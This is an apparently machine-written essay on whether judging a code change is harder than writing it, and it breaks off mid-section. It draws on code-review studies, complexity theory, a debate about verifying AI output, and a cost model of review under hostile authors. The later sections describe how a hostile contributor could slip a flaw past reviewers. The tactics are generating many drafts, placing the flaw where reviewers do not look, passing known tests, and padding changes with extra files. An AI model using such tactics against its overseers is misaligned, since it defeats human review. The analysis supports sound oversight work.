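# Is judging a code change harder than writing one? How the answer depends on the contributor's intent

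## What is being compared when we ask which is harder

Code review is the examination of a proposed change to a computer program by someone other than its author, usually before the change becomes part of the program. In 1976 Fagan formalized the practice as the "inspection", a meeting where a group went through code line by line. Few teams still hold such meetings. Today a reviewer typically reads the change alone on a screen, comments on lines they have questions about, and approves the change once satisfied. In a book chapter on its own practice, Google describes doing this for essentially every change its engineers make. Many open-source projects (programs whose code anyone may read and propose edits to) do something similar.

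Each change therefore takes work from two people, and it is not obvious who has the harder job. The question has practical importance now that AI systems can write a change in minutes. If judging a change takes much less work than writing one, a few reviewers can supervise a lot of machine output; otherwise, they are the bottleneck. The answer depends on what "harder" measures, which tasks are being compared, and what the reviewer may assume about the author.

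### A twelve-line fix, from submission to merge

In an invented example, a small open-source program keeps membership lists for sports clubs. Members who joined on 29 February get no renewal reminder in non-leap years. One user, who can program, spends an afternoon tracing the cause to a routine that works out the next anniversary of a date. When the anniversary does not exist, the routine returns nothing and the reminder code skips the member. She writes twelve lines of code. Nine make the routine fall back to 28 February, and three add a test, which runs the routine on a known date and compares the result with the right answer.

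Those twelve lines are a code change, a set of edits to an existing program submitted for acceptance. Users of GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects, call it a pull request. The size is ordinary. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a median of 24 lines across about nine million changes at Google and cites medians of 11 to 32 for open-source projects.

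She uploads the change with a description of the bug and the remedy. The project's server runs the existing tests, which all pass. A maintainer, who has the authority to merge changes (accept them into the program) and is responsible for them afterwards, reads the twelve lines and asks why the date should be 28 February and not 1 March. The contributor replies that club rules don't allow a membership to run past its year, and she adds a comment to the code explaining this. The maintainer approves and merges the change, having spent twenty minutes on it. Larger organisations follow much the same steps, and at Google over 80% of changes need at most one such round of comments and answers. The reviewer and the maintainer can also be different people. In *Why Does Code Review Work for Open Source Software Communities?*, Alami, Cohn and Wasowski describe one project, Apache Allura, where any member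 may review a change but the maintainer decides whether to merge it.

The merge was a mistake. The anniversary routine never produced a date for these members, so years ago somebody added a rule to the billing code that charges them on 1 March. That rule is still there, in a file the change does not touch. The program will now charge these members on 28 February and again the next day, and no test covers the case.

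A reviewer can make a false acceptance, by merging a change that the project should have refused, or a false rejection, by refusing one that it should have merged. The detection rate is the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds. In this review it was zero, because the reviewer missed the only defect, the double charge. The double charge counts as a defect only relative to a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. Here the specification consists of a bug description and the unwritten expectation that people are charged once.

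### What review is for

Catching the double charge is the job most programmers would name first. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied reviewing at Microsoft in 2012. Of the 873 programmers who answered their survey, 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing, and 39% put improving the code first (better readability, less dead code). When Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by hand, they found that only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a missed corner case, while 29% concerned improvements to the code.

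Google's history fits that pattern. One of its first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the main reason for introducing review was to make programmers write code that other programmers could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. Two of the 44 engineers the researchers surveyed about a recent change said the review comments had found a bug. Programmers who write scientific software seem to share the view. In the survey for *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 85% agreed that review reduces bugs and 92% that it makes code easier to maintain.

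*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), by contrast, argues that finding defects is the central purpose of review, and cites the same Microsoft survey in support. The survey supports this as a description of what programmers want from review, but the evidence of what they get is in the comments.

Somebody also has to decide whether the project wants the change at all. A draft statement for reviewers, posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (2007), had them attest that a patch was a worthwhile addition and free of serious known issues. A reply on the list objected that reviewers should vouch only for correctness and leave "worthwhile" to others. Google splits the work roughly that way. One engineer checks that the code is correct and understandable, and an owner of that part of the program asks whether it belongs there and whether the team can maintain it.

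Finally, review spreads knowledge, so after the merge two people know how the program treats 29 February. At Google, developers in their first year typically receive more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, which Sadowski and colleagues interpret as a sign that review educates. Reviewing therefore includes some teaching, and it would be odd to count all the hours spent on it as time spent judging.

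### Four meanings of "harder"

Measured in hours, the twelve-line fix was harder to write than to judge, since writing it took an afternoon and judging it took twenty minutes. Google's logs show a similar pattern. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median developer there reviewed about four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, which by crude division is about forty minutes per change. The median developer also wrote about three changes a week. Even if meetings and email took up half of a forty-hour week, that would leave nearly six hours to write each one. These are mostly small changes by colleagues, though, and figures from elsewhere are less reliable. The 6.4 hours a week that Sadowski and colleagues cite for open-source developers is the developers' own estimate. Such estimates may call for some caution, since developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin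 network, generally don't know how many hours they spend on review, according to meeting notes in diyhpl.us' *Code review survey and complaints* (2019).

Comparing the skill required gives the opposite answer, that reviewing the change was harder. The contributor had to understand one routine and the calendar to write the fix, while the maintainer had to know that the billing code worked around the same routine to catch the double charge. Programmers surveyed by Bacchelli and Bird said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Changes pile up where few people have the necessary knowledge. Atack's *On Reviewing, and Helping Those Who Do It* describes several hundred changes open at any moment in Bitcoin Core, a handful of people reviewing on a given day, and even fewer able to review the harder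 ones.

It is less clear which task is harder to do reliably. The author can get the routine wrong ten times in private, run her test, and try again. The maintainer gives one verdict and has no test that would expose a wrong one. Whether that makes the maintainer's job hard depends on the standard the project sets. *Respectful Code Reviews*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, reminds reviewers that approval does not mean "I vouch my immortal soul this will never fail". The draft Linux statement likewise disclaimed any guarantee that a patch would work. Google does not expect review to be perfect either, since it treats review as one of several layers of defence. By that standard, twenty minutes on twelve lines is a respectable job. It would be far too little if the clubs insisted that the program must never charge anyone twice.

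We can also compare the consequences of a mistake, which have little to do with how much effort either person put in. If the maintainer had spotted the problem, the contributor would have had to do one more round of edits. Nobody did, so the clubs owe refunds and the maintainer has to answer the emails. Wrongly rejecting the change would have done less harm here, since a few members would have kept missing their reminders and a volunteer might not have come back. Much also depends on whether a project can undo a merge. Google's engineers can create a rollback, a change that reverses an earlier one, in seconds, but reversing these twelve lines would not return anybody's money.

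### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Whether judging a change is harder than writing it depends on who would do the writing. The contributor spent most of her afternoon finding the cause. After reading the cause in her description, the maintainer, who knows the program, could write the twelve lines in ten minutes. The review therefore took less time than the contributor's afternoon but more than the maintainer's ten minutes. For a maintainer deciding whether to accept outside contributions, the relevant comparison is with the ten minutes. Both times are shorter for an agent-written change, meaning one produced largely by an AI system that edits and runs code itself, because the maintainer can run such a system too.

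Judging someone else's code also sets a lower bar than writing one's own. The Software Sustainability Institute's *constructive code critique* asks reviewers to judge whether code is "good enough", even if they would have written it differently. The programmer Simon Willison (2019) quotes a similar rule from Google's guidance, which says reviewers should favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it isn't perfect. A reviewer who follows these rules does not have to search for the best solution.

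Another comparison is between finding a flaw and confirming one that somebody has pointed out. Suppose a second reader suggests that the maintainer create a member who joined on 29 February 2020, run the billing for 28 February and 1 March 2023, and count the charges. Two minutes later the maintainer has found two charges instead of one. Without the suggestion, the maintainer might have taken an hour to find the flaw, or might never have found it. The theory of computation has formal results about gaps of this kind, but a reviewer usually starts without such a suggestion. And if the change had been sound, no equally short demonstration would have shown it.

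The maintainer did check that the fix works, and the reminders now go out. Checking that it does nothing else is a much larger task, because the answer lies partly in code that the change doesn't touch. The Turing Way's *Who Reviews?*, from a handbook on research practice, advises reading no more than 500 lines an hour, a pace at which twelve lines take about a minute and a half. If the code that relies on the anniversary routine runs to 600 lines, reading it all takes well over an hour, which is longer than the handbook recommends for one sitting. One of Bacchelli and Bird's respondents likewise said that reviewing a small change in unfamiliar code often requires reading far more than the change itself. An approval can easily cover less than that. At Google, the approving engineer asserts that the code does what it is said to do and is understandable, and the maintainer of the club program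 could honestly have asserted both.

### Three kinds of contributor, and the customary assumption

Nothing in the twelve lines reveals why they lead to a double charge. Three quite different authors could have submitted them, character for character.

A good-faith contributor, such as the user who gave up her afternoon, tries to make the change correct, and any defects are accidents. A careless contributor means no harm but has not checked or understood the change. An example is someone who asks an AI system for a fix, sees the tests pass and submits the result unread. A hostile contributor wants the project to accept a harmful change and picks one that will be hard to notice. Such a person might have discovered the 1 March rule first and realised that an honest-looking repair in another file would turn it into a double charge. An agent-written change can come from any of the three, so knowing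 how a change was produced is not enough to tell which kind of contributor sent it.

Guides commonly tell reviewers to assume good faith. The Turing Way advises them to "always assume good faith on both sides", because review involves criticism, potentially between strangers. Chromium asks them to assume competence and goodwill, and explains that a bad change usually means one party lacks information the other has. MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* tells reviewers to assume that the author already considered the alternatives they are about to suggest. Google says its whole process is optimised around trusting its engineers to do the right thing.

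Much of this is sensible advice about manners, but it also affects what a reviewer treats as evidence. A reviewer who assumes good faith can take the description as an honest account of the change's purpose and read the code with that in mind. The description may still be incomplete (Bacchelli and Bird heard complaints about changes that did much more than their authors mentioned), but the reviewer has no reason to think the author left something out on purpose.

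Testing is also partly the author's job. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) suggests that authors run the easy tests before review so that reviewers don't spend time on problems those tests would catch. A bilingual copy of Google's guide for reviewers, *在程式碼審查中要注意的事項 (What to look for in a code review)*, says that authors should usually have tested a change well enough for it to work by the time it reaches review, but that reviewers should still think about edge cases.

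Reviewers also rely a good deal on the author's answers to their questions. The maintainer of the club program took the contributor's word for the rule about memberships running past their year instead of looking it up. At Microsoft, reviewers talked to the author in person between 20% and 40% of the time, and under the draft Linux statement, reviewers declared that they were satisfied with the submitter's responses to their comments. All of this saves the reviewer from redoing work the author has already done, but it saves less when the author is careless or hostile.

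The presumption is less favourable in some communities than in others. A Linux developer told Alami and colleagues that his community practises "rejection by default". Alami and colleagues describe its frequent refusals as a deliberate way to limit the flow of contributions. A reviewer can presume that a patch is not good enough yet without suspecting anyone of sabotage. This presumption about quality is weaker for contributors with a strong reputation. Some senior contributors admitted to Alami and colleagues that reviewers treat them more respectfully because of their standing, or even that they can commit code without review.

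## What the theory of computation says about checking and producing

Computer scientists have a formal version of the idea that checking is easier than producing, which concerns two classes of problems called P and NP. People who expect review to take little effort often appeal to it.

Suppose a sports club has thirty teams and three time slots on a Saturday. Some players belong to two teams, so the club secretary keeps a list of sixty pairs of teams that must not play at the same time. She can check a timetable in a few minutes by going down the list. Making one is much more work. There are about 200 trillion ways to spread thirty teams over three slots. Clever methods skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that stays fast for every list of pairs as the number of teams grows.

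P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems, such as "does a timetable exist?" P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check that quickly. In the timetable problem, the certificate is the timetable. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the timetable problem is outside P.

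### Why the rule holds inside NP

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that this tells us little about problems in general. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so studying it shows that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. A survey taken at a swimming pool would overestimate how many people can swim for the same reason.

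A claim that no timetable works can be hard to check. Sometimes there is a short proof. If four teams all share players with one another, for example, three slots can't hold them. In other cases nobody knows a short proof, and the secretary can only keep searching. John D. Cook makes the general point in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that showing a solution proves one exists, but somebody who claims there is none has to explain how they know they looked hard enough.

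A reviewer is usually on this harder side. In the club program, the test member who joined on 29 February 2020 is a certificate that the change has a defect. A maintainer who approves the change is claiming that no input triggers a defect. One commenter under Wentworth's post similarly described checking that a plan contains no hidden message as closer to co-NP, the class of questions where every "no" has a short certificate but a "yes" may have none.

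P and NP also describe how work grows as problems get larger, so they don't predict how long a maintainer needs to review a twelve-line change.

### Programs that halt, and programs that might

Wentworth's counterexample lies outside NP. Somebody asks for a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes. This is trivial to write, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

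Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts or runs for ever. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would loop for ever if the checker returned "halts" and stop if it returned "runs for ever", so the checker would be wrong either way. Less contrived programs can also be hard to judge. A few lines of code can search the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding it. Whether such a number exists has been an open question since 1742, so nobody knows whether the program halts.

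Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as "never charges a member twice", no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text, such as its length. It also doesn't apply to a program taken alone. As a commenter noted, a single program either halts or doesn't, so one of two trivial programs, one printing "yes" and the other "no", gives the right answer, even if we can't tell which. The theorem therefore rules out a universal procedure that judges every change for the maintainer, but it can't show that the twelve-line fix is hard to judge.

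Another commenter found the comparison uneven because it sets writing one program against judging all of them. The commenter thought the fair counterpart would be generating every program that halts, and that this was impossible too. In fact, a computer can do it by running all programs a little at a time and listing each one that stops. Deciding which programs halt is still impossible, and the list doesn't settle it because a program that is missing may be added later.

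The same commenter gave a simpler example. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but a person who receives only the product has no known fast way of telling that it is the product of exactly two primes. Cook uses almost the same multiplication to show that checking can be much easier than producing. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Both examples are correct, and they differ in whether the checker receives the factors along with the product. The contributor to the club program is like the person who did the multiplying, because she knows what she looked at and why she chose 28 February. How hard the maintainer's job is depends a good deal on how much of that she passes on and whether it is true.

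In a more technical objection to Wentworth's post that starts from the same point, one commenter argued that P and NP classify problems, not particular methods of proof. For one fixed method of proof, checking may well take longer than producing. But if we can choose any valid method, checking never has to be harder, because the checker can ignore the submitted proof and run whatever procedure finds the proofs.

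In code review, this means a maintainer can always discard the submission and write the fix in ten minutes. That limits the work needed to get a fix, but not the work of judging the contributor's version, which the maintainer still knows nothing about. Rewriting wouldn't have helped here either, because a maintainer who had forgotten the billing rule would probably have written much the same twelve lines, with the same double charge.

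### The argument under Wentworth's post

Wentworth left the application to AI to the comments, where a critic and a defender of the post argued about it at length.

The critic gave everyday cases in which checking is easier than producing. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, people often detect fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and they can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. The critic thought these cases more relevant than the halting problem to whether people can delegate work to AI, because they turn up wherever people want to delegate. The critic saw the halting problem as a puzzle about borderline cases. It is easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall, but very hard to judge whether a pile that is barely over six inches is tall enough. A customer who can't tell can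 ask for a taller pile, and someone who receives a baffling program can ask for another one.

The defender replied that the difficulty comes from adversaries more than from borderline cases. A checker has to cope with every possible input, and an adversary looks for the inputs that fool it. Such an input may also fool the person using the checker, who then won't think to ask for another. The defender also thought the everyday examples were a biased sample, since people mostly outsource work that is easy to check. Reviewing papers is easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence.

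The critic answered that under that rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not certainty. The critic conceded that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But confirming a flaw is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out, and people could use AI systems to find flaws for them to check. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, makes the same case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are not good at finding all the bugs in a large body of code but find it much easier to judge whether a suspected bug is real. The critic asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out.

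The defender thought that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any was very weak evidence that they were rare. The critic didn't accept that the question was untestable. We can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred to confirm. In software we can also settle the argument by experiment, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can attack the system and see whether the attack works. The critic had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once it was pointed out.

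A third commenter was puzzled by what this would achieve. An AI system would point out a problem, somebody would fix it, and the system would point out another, without anyone ever having grounds to believe that the code does exactly what they want. Another commenter suggested that the two sides were defending different claims, both probably true: that handling all inputs is harder than handling one, and that finding a telling example is harder than confirming it.

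That description of the dispute seems right to me, but the claims don't matter equally to a maintainer deciding whether to merge. The decision is easy if anyone has found a serious flaw. It is harder when nobody has objected, and then the value of a second reader depends on how often that reader finds the flaws that exist. The critic's argument is about confirming flaws and includes no estimate of how many get found.

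Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he guesses that much of his disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano comes from Christiano's belief that verification is generally easy. Some commenters disputed this account. One objected that Christiano's slogan is that verification is *easier* than generation, while Wentworth was attacking the claim that it is *easy*. Judging a code change may take half as long as writing it and still be too hard for anyone the project can find. Wentworth answered a similar complaint by saying that a single property can block delegation if it is both essential and hard to verify, however easy the rest may be. In the club program, nearly everything about the fix was easy to check, but the fact that it charged people twice was not.

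### Sending unclear changes back

In reply to Rice's theorem, the critic under Wentworth's post argued that a sensible programmer who wants a program that halts will write one that obviously halts. If someone submits a program and the critic can't tell whether it halts, the critic's answer is "I'm just going to send it back."

This works as a way around the impossibility result. Another commenter gave a rule for the simplest cases, which is to accept a program if it contains no loops and no routines that call themselves. Every such program halts, and checking for loops is quick. The rule doesn't conflict with Turing's or Rice's results because it doesn't classify every program correctly, and it rejects many programs that halt. Any rule that always gives an answer and never accepts a program that runs forever must wrongly reject some programs that halt.

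Some of these restrictions are more burdensome than others. The ban on loops would exclude almost all useful software, including the club program, which has to go through the club's members one by one. But as a commenter observed, most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They offer a simple formatting language instead, and visitors lose little. For a code change, a restriction usually means another round of work for the author, who has to split the change up or explain it better. The Linux developers who practise "rejection by default" evidently think the extra work is worthwhile, but a small project with few volunteers might not.

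The reply is much weaker against a change that looks obviously correct but isn't. A ban on loops can be checked mechanically, whereas a maintainer can be wrong in thinking a change is clear, as happened with the club program. The twelve lines were short, tidy and well explained, so the maintainer had no reason to send them back. Experts make this mistake even with honest work. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the gap.

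A harmful change from a good-faith contributor looks clear only by bad luck. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand harmful versions of a change looks perfectly clear to the maintainer. An honest contributor who makes a harmful mistake will produce such a version one time in a thousand, and the maintainer will send back the rest. A hostile contributor can keep drafting, discard every version that looks odd, and submit one that looks clear. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts looks clear is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% after a thousand drafts and 95% after three thousand.

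The attacker also has to guess what this maintainer will find clear, so the real odds of success may be worse. Writing a thousand drafts is a forbidding amount of work for a person, but less so for someone with an AI system that produces each in minutes. The critic accepted that a subtle trick could get past the "send it back" rule, and relied on someone else to point it out. The rule protects the maintainer from confusing changes, but the maintainer needs another safeguard against misleading ones.

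### Wei's conditions, applied to code

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei takes a more practical approach than the theorists, listing some tasks that are easier to check than to do and others that are not. Sudoku puzzles are slow to solve but trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Code appears in more than one place on his list, and he thinks that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own.

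Wei's interest is in which tasks AI systems will learn. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He names five conditions that make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- one can check many solutions at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution, which he calls low noise
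- one can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Programming exercises on websites such as LeetCode meet most of these conditions, because somebody has prepared a thorough set of tests in advance. Wei regards such preparation as a general way to make checking easier. With good tests, people can check whether code is correct without the tedious work of reading it.

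The change to the club program does less well. Its tests run in seconds, and a server could run them on a hundred changes at once. But the maintainer and the contributor had to discuss whether 28 February was the right date, so they did not agree from the start on what a good solution was. There is also no obvious scale for ranking two fixes when one is faster and the other easier to read. The check was noisy as well, since every test passed even though the change was wrong. *Testing v. informal reasoning*, on the programmer Dan Luu's site, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Luu disputes the conclusion that reasoning about code therefore matters more than testing it. He has a point, since the maintainer's reasoning also missed the double charge, and a test for it would have taken five minutes to write.

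How noisy a test is also depends on who wrote the code. When contributors are trying to get the program right, passing the tests is decent evidence of quality, because mistakes tend to make a test fail. A hostile contributor runs the same tests first and submits a harmful change only if it passes. The tests still take seconds to run, but passing them no longer helps the maintainer tell this change from an honest one.

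One of Wei's examples shows how much the difficulty of checking depends on what we check for. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, he says, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site is working properly. That is roughly true for ordinary use, which the layperson can check by signing in, posting a photograph and seeing it appear. To verify that the site is *secure*, somebody would have to consider anything that anyone could do, including sending a malformed photograph or a request that no button on the page would ever send. Even "working properly" covers more than a quick look can check, since a visitor to the club program who joined on 3 June would find nothing wrong with it.

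If Wei's law holds, AI systems should improve fastest on the parts of programming that are easy to check, such as passing a given set of tests. The defects left for human reviewers to find in agent-written changes would then mostly be the kinds that are hard to check for.

### What it costs to say what the program should do

Much of the difficulty so far comes from not having a complete specification. If the club program had one, written in a formal language that a computer can process, the maintainer could ask for a mathematical proof that the changed program satisfies it. One commenter under Wentworth's post noted that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, but checking a proof that it does is a routine calculation. Supplying a proof with the code would therefore move the hard work from the reviewer to the author.

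But somebody has to write the specification first. This is easy for some programs. A routine that sorts a list must return the same items in order, and that one sentence covers every sorting method, including ones that run to hundreds of lines. Billing is harder to specify. "Charge every member once a year" does not cover a member who leaves in March and rejoins in May, a card payment that fails and goes through on the second attempt, a family that shares one membership, or someone who joined on 29 February. Each case needs a rule, and the billing code consists largely of those rules. A specification that settled all of them could easily be as long as the code and take as long to write, and it would have its own mistakes, so somebody would have to review it too.

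A proof also can't repair a wrong specification. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains that a proof establishes that the program matches the specification exactly, but leaves open whether the specification fits the world. If the specification for the anniversary routine had required it to return 28 February in non-leap years, the twelve lines would have satisfied it, and members would still have paid twice.

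For some qualities, nobody knows how to write the specification. In a discussion under Wentworth's later post, one participant gives the example of choosing the best refrigerator according to one's own long-term values. Another replies that this is not a problem in the complexity-theory sense, because nobody can state it formally, so it makes little sense to ask whether it belongs to NP. The same is true of judging whether a change is readable or whether a project should want it at all, and such judgements take up a good part of a real review. We can't use P, NP or Rice's theorem to determine how hard they are.

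Projects can still write partial specifications, and these are often worth writing. "No member pays twice within 300 days" takes one line, and a test based on it would have caught the double charge if it included a member who joined on 29 February. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, so the list covers the mistakes that the developers have already imagined. In an open-source project the list is usually public, so a hostile contributor can read it and look for harm that no rule forbids.

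## A cost model of review under good and bad faith

When a maintainer should stop reading twelve lines depends on what the maintainer's time is worth, how likely a defect is, and how much damage it would do if it got through. The theorems don't help with this decision, but a small model can combine these factors. All the numbers in it are invented, and they matter less than how the answer changes when we vary them.

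### When to stop reading

Suppose an hour of reviewing costs c and the reviewer spends t hours. The change contains a defect with probability p, and the project loses L if the reviewer misses it. The simplest assumption about missing it is that every extra hour cuts the chance by the same proportion, which gives exp(−t/τ). The constant τ (the Greek letter tau) is a number of hours that describes how slowly defects yield to inspection. After τ hours the reviewer has a 63% chance of having found a defect that is there, and after 2τ hours an 86% chance. The expected cost of handling the change is then

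c·t + p·L·exp(−t/τ)

where the first term is the reviewer's time and the second is the risk that remains. Reading on makes sense for as long as another minute removes more risk than it costs. The two are equal when c = (pL/τ)·exp(−t/τ), and solving for t gives the best review time:

t = τ·ln(pL/(cτ))

This holds when pL exceeds cτ. Otherwise even the first minute of review costs more than it saves, so merging the change unread is cheapest. The remaining risk at the best stopping point is always cτ, so the total cost is c·(t + τ).

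For a good-faith contributor, take c = 100, p = 0.1, L = 5,000 and τ = 0.5. The best review lasts 0.5·ln(10), or about 1.15 hours, and costs about 165, of which 115 is time and 50 is risk. A twenty-minute review, like the one the club program's maintainer did, would cost about 290, most of it risk. A reviewer who spends the optimal time still misses one defect in ten, and so merges about one defective change per hundred submissions, because searching longer would cost more than it saves.

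### One hostile author in a thousand

Suppose the same change comes from an unknown account, and that one such stranger in a thousand is hostile. A deliberate flaw might copy the card details of every member of every club, so let L be 5,000,000. Its author would have designed it to escape notice, so let τ be 5 hours. This adds 0.001 × 5,000,000 × exp(−t/5) to the expected cost. Before any review, when t = 0, the added term is 5,000, ten times the 500 expected from honest mistakes.

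The best review time is now 5·ln(10), or about 11.5 hours, and the expected cost is about 1,650. Both are ten times the earlier figures only because the invented numbers keep pL/(cτ) at 10. Honest mistakes hardly affect the result, because a reviewer who spends eleven hours on twelve lines and the surrounding code will have found them. A reviewer who ignored the stranger's possible motives and stopped after 1.15 hours would miss a designed flaw 79% of the time, and the total expected cost would be about 4,100.

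If a change took four hours to write, judging it takes less work than writing it when the contributor is trustworthy, but nearly three times as much when the same code comes from a stranger. If an AI system wrote the change in six minutes, judging it takes about 12 times as long as writing it when the contributor is trustworthy and 115 times as long when the contributor is a stranger.

The maintainer can also use the model to decide which changes to refuse. A fix worth 1,000 to the project justifies a review that costs 165, but not one that costs 1,650. A maintainer who follows the model therefore accepts a change worth between those two figures from a trusted author and refuses it, unread, from a stranger. The maintainer can also ask a trusted colleague to write the fix again, which costs 400 for the writing and 165 for the review, or 565 in total, compared with 1,650 to review the stranger's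 version. With these numbers, rewriting is cheaper for any change that takes a colleague less than about fifteen hours. If the maintainer can produce the fix in six minutes with an AI system, and trusts that system as much as a colleague, the stranger's main contribution is the bug report.

### How the answer moves

The chance that the author is hostile has a large effect on the result. The table keeps everything else fixed, including the honest mistakes.

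| Chance that the author is hostile | Best review time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.15 hours | 165 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 hours | 205 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 hours | 540 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.5 hours | 1,650 |
| 1 in 100 | 23 hours | 2,800 |

If one in ten thousand changes is hostile, the reviewer spends less than two hours and accepts most of the risk, because finding a hidden flaw would take more time than its expected damage justifies. At one in a thousand, the search becomes worthwhile and takes more than a working day. Nobody knows where in this range a typical open-source project falls, because nobody can count the hostile changes that reviewers missed.

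The best review time grows only logarithmically with the loss L. Making the loss ten times as large adds 2.3τ, which is 1.15 hours for an honest mistake and 11.5 for a designed flaw. The constant τ usually matters more because it also multiplies the logarithm. If we double τ to an hour for the good-faith contributor, the best review time grows to 1.6 hours and the cost to about 260. As τ increases further, the best review time peaks at about 1.8 hours and then falls. When τ reaches 5, the reviewer does best to read nothing and bear the full expected loss of 500. A sensible reviewer can therefore spend less time looking for a well-enough hidden flaw than for an ordinary one.

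The model assumes that reviewers eventually find every defect, but a maintainer who has never heard of the 1 March billing rule could read the twelve lines all week and not find the double charge. Reviewers also get tired, so they probably find less in the eleventh hour of review than the model predicts. Correcting for either would further raise the estimated effort of reviewing the stranger's change.

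### Honest mistakes and chosen flaws

A hostile author's flaw takes longer to find partly because the author can choose where to put it. Suppose a change affects 20 places in a program and each takes half an hour to inspect properly, so a reviewer with two hours can inspect four. A reviewer who knows that 80% of honest mistakes fall in four particular places will inspect those and find 80% of the mistakes. A hostile author who also knows this will put the flaw in one of the other sixteen, and the reviewer will miss it.

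A reviewer who inspects four of the twenty places at random has a 20% chance of catching a hostile author's flaw, wherever it is. If the author knows the reviewer's habits, no other use of the two hours guarantees a better chance, because with four inspections, the average place has a one in five chance of being inspected. Reaching 80% would take sixteen inspections and eight hours.

However, random inspection also finds only 20% of honest mistakes. A reviewer who chooses between the two plans by coin toss finds 50% of honest mistakes and 10% of hostile flaws, so each percentage point gained against hostile flaws means losing three against honest mistakes. Which plan is better depends on the expected losses. If these are 500 from honest mistakes and 5,000 from hostile flaws, random inspection leaves an expected loss of 4,400, and the fixed plan leaves 5,100. If hostile authors are ten times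 rarer, the fixed plan is better, leaving 600 compared with 800 for random inspection.

The figure of 80% has some basis in studies of real programs. *From Verification to Herding* (2026) cites analyses of large industrial programs in which 20% of the files contained 80% of the defects. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found all the known defects of a long-established library of numerical routines in 20% of its components. The concentration was weaker in Eclipse, a large programming tool, where *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications* (2009) reports that the biggest 20% of programs had about 61% of the defects. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that more than 80% of modules had no known faults, although most of the faulty modules had only one.

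Most of these figures describe where defects were eventually found, which is harder to predict than to record afterwards. In the numerical library, no measure of the code explained why most components had stayed free of defects through three decades of heavy use. The Eclipse figure is probably the fairest guide to how well reviewers could choose where to look, because they can see how big a file is. All four figures describe whole programs, and defects may be distributed differently within a single change.

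Reviewers' attention also varies predictably with the order and number of files in a change. In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), 34 participants found a particular defect when its file came first in the change, and only 18 found it when the file came last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) estimates that each additional file in a change lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten extra files would lower the odds by 60%. Receiving a comment isn't the same as having a defect found, but a hostile author might add files to a change to make discussion of a particular file less likely.

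### What ticket inspectors have in common with reviewers

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, when the United States wanted ways to check compliance with arms control treaties. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector verifies that another party follows certain rules. That party may gain by breaking them, and the inspector usually can't check everything.

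His simplest example is ticket inspection on public transport. If inspectors checked every passenger, everybody would pay and the checks would be wasted, but if they checked nobody, nobody would pay. In the stable outcome, both sides randomise. Inspectors check a passenger with probability fare/fine, which makes riding without a ticket cost the same on average as buying one. For a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, they check one passenger in twenty. The share of passengers who don't pay is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so if a check costs 2, one in thirty doesn't pay.

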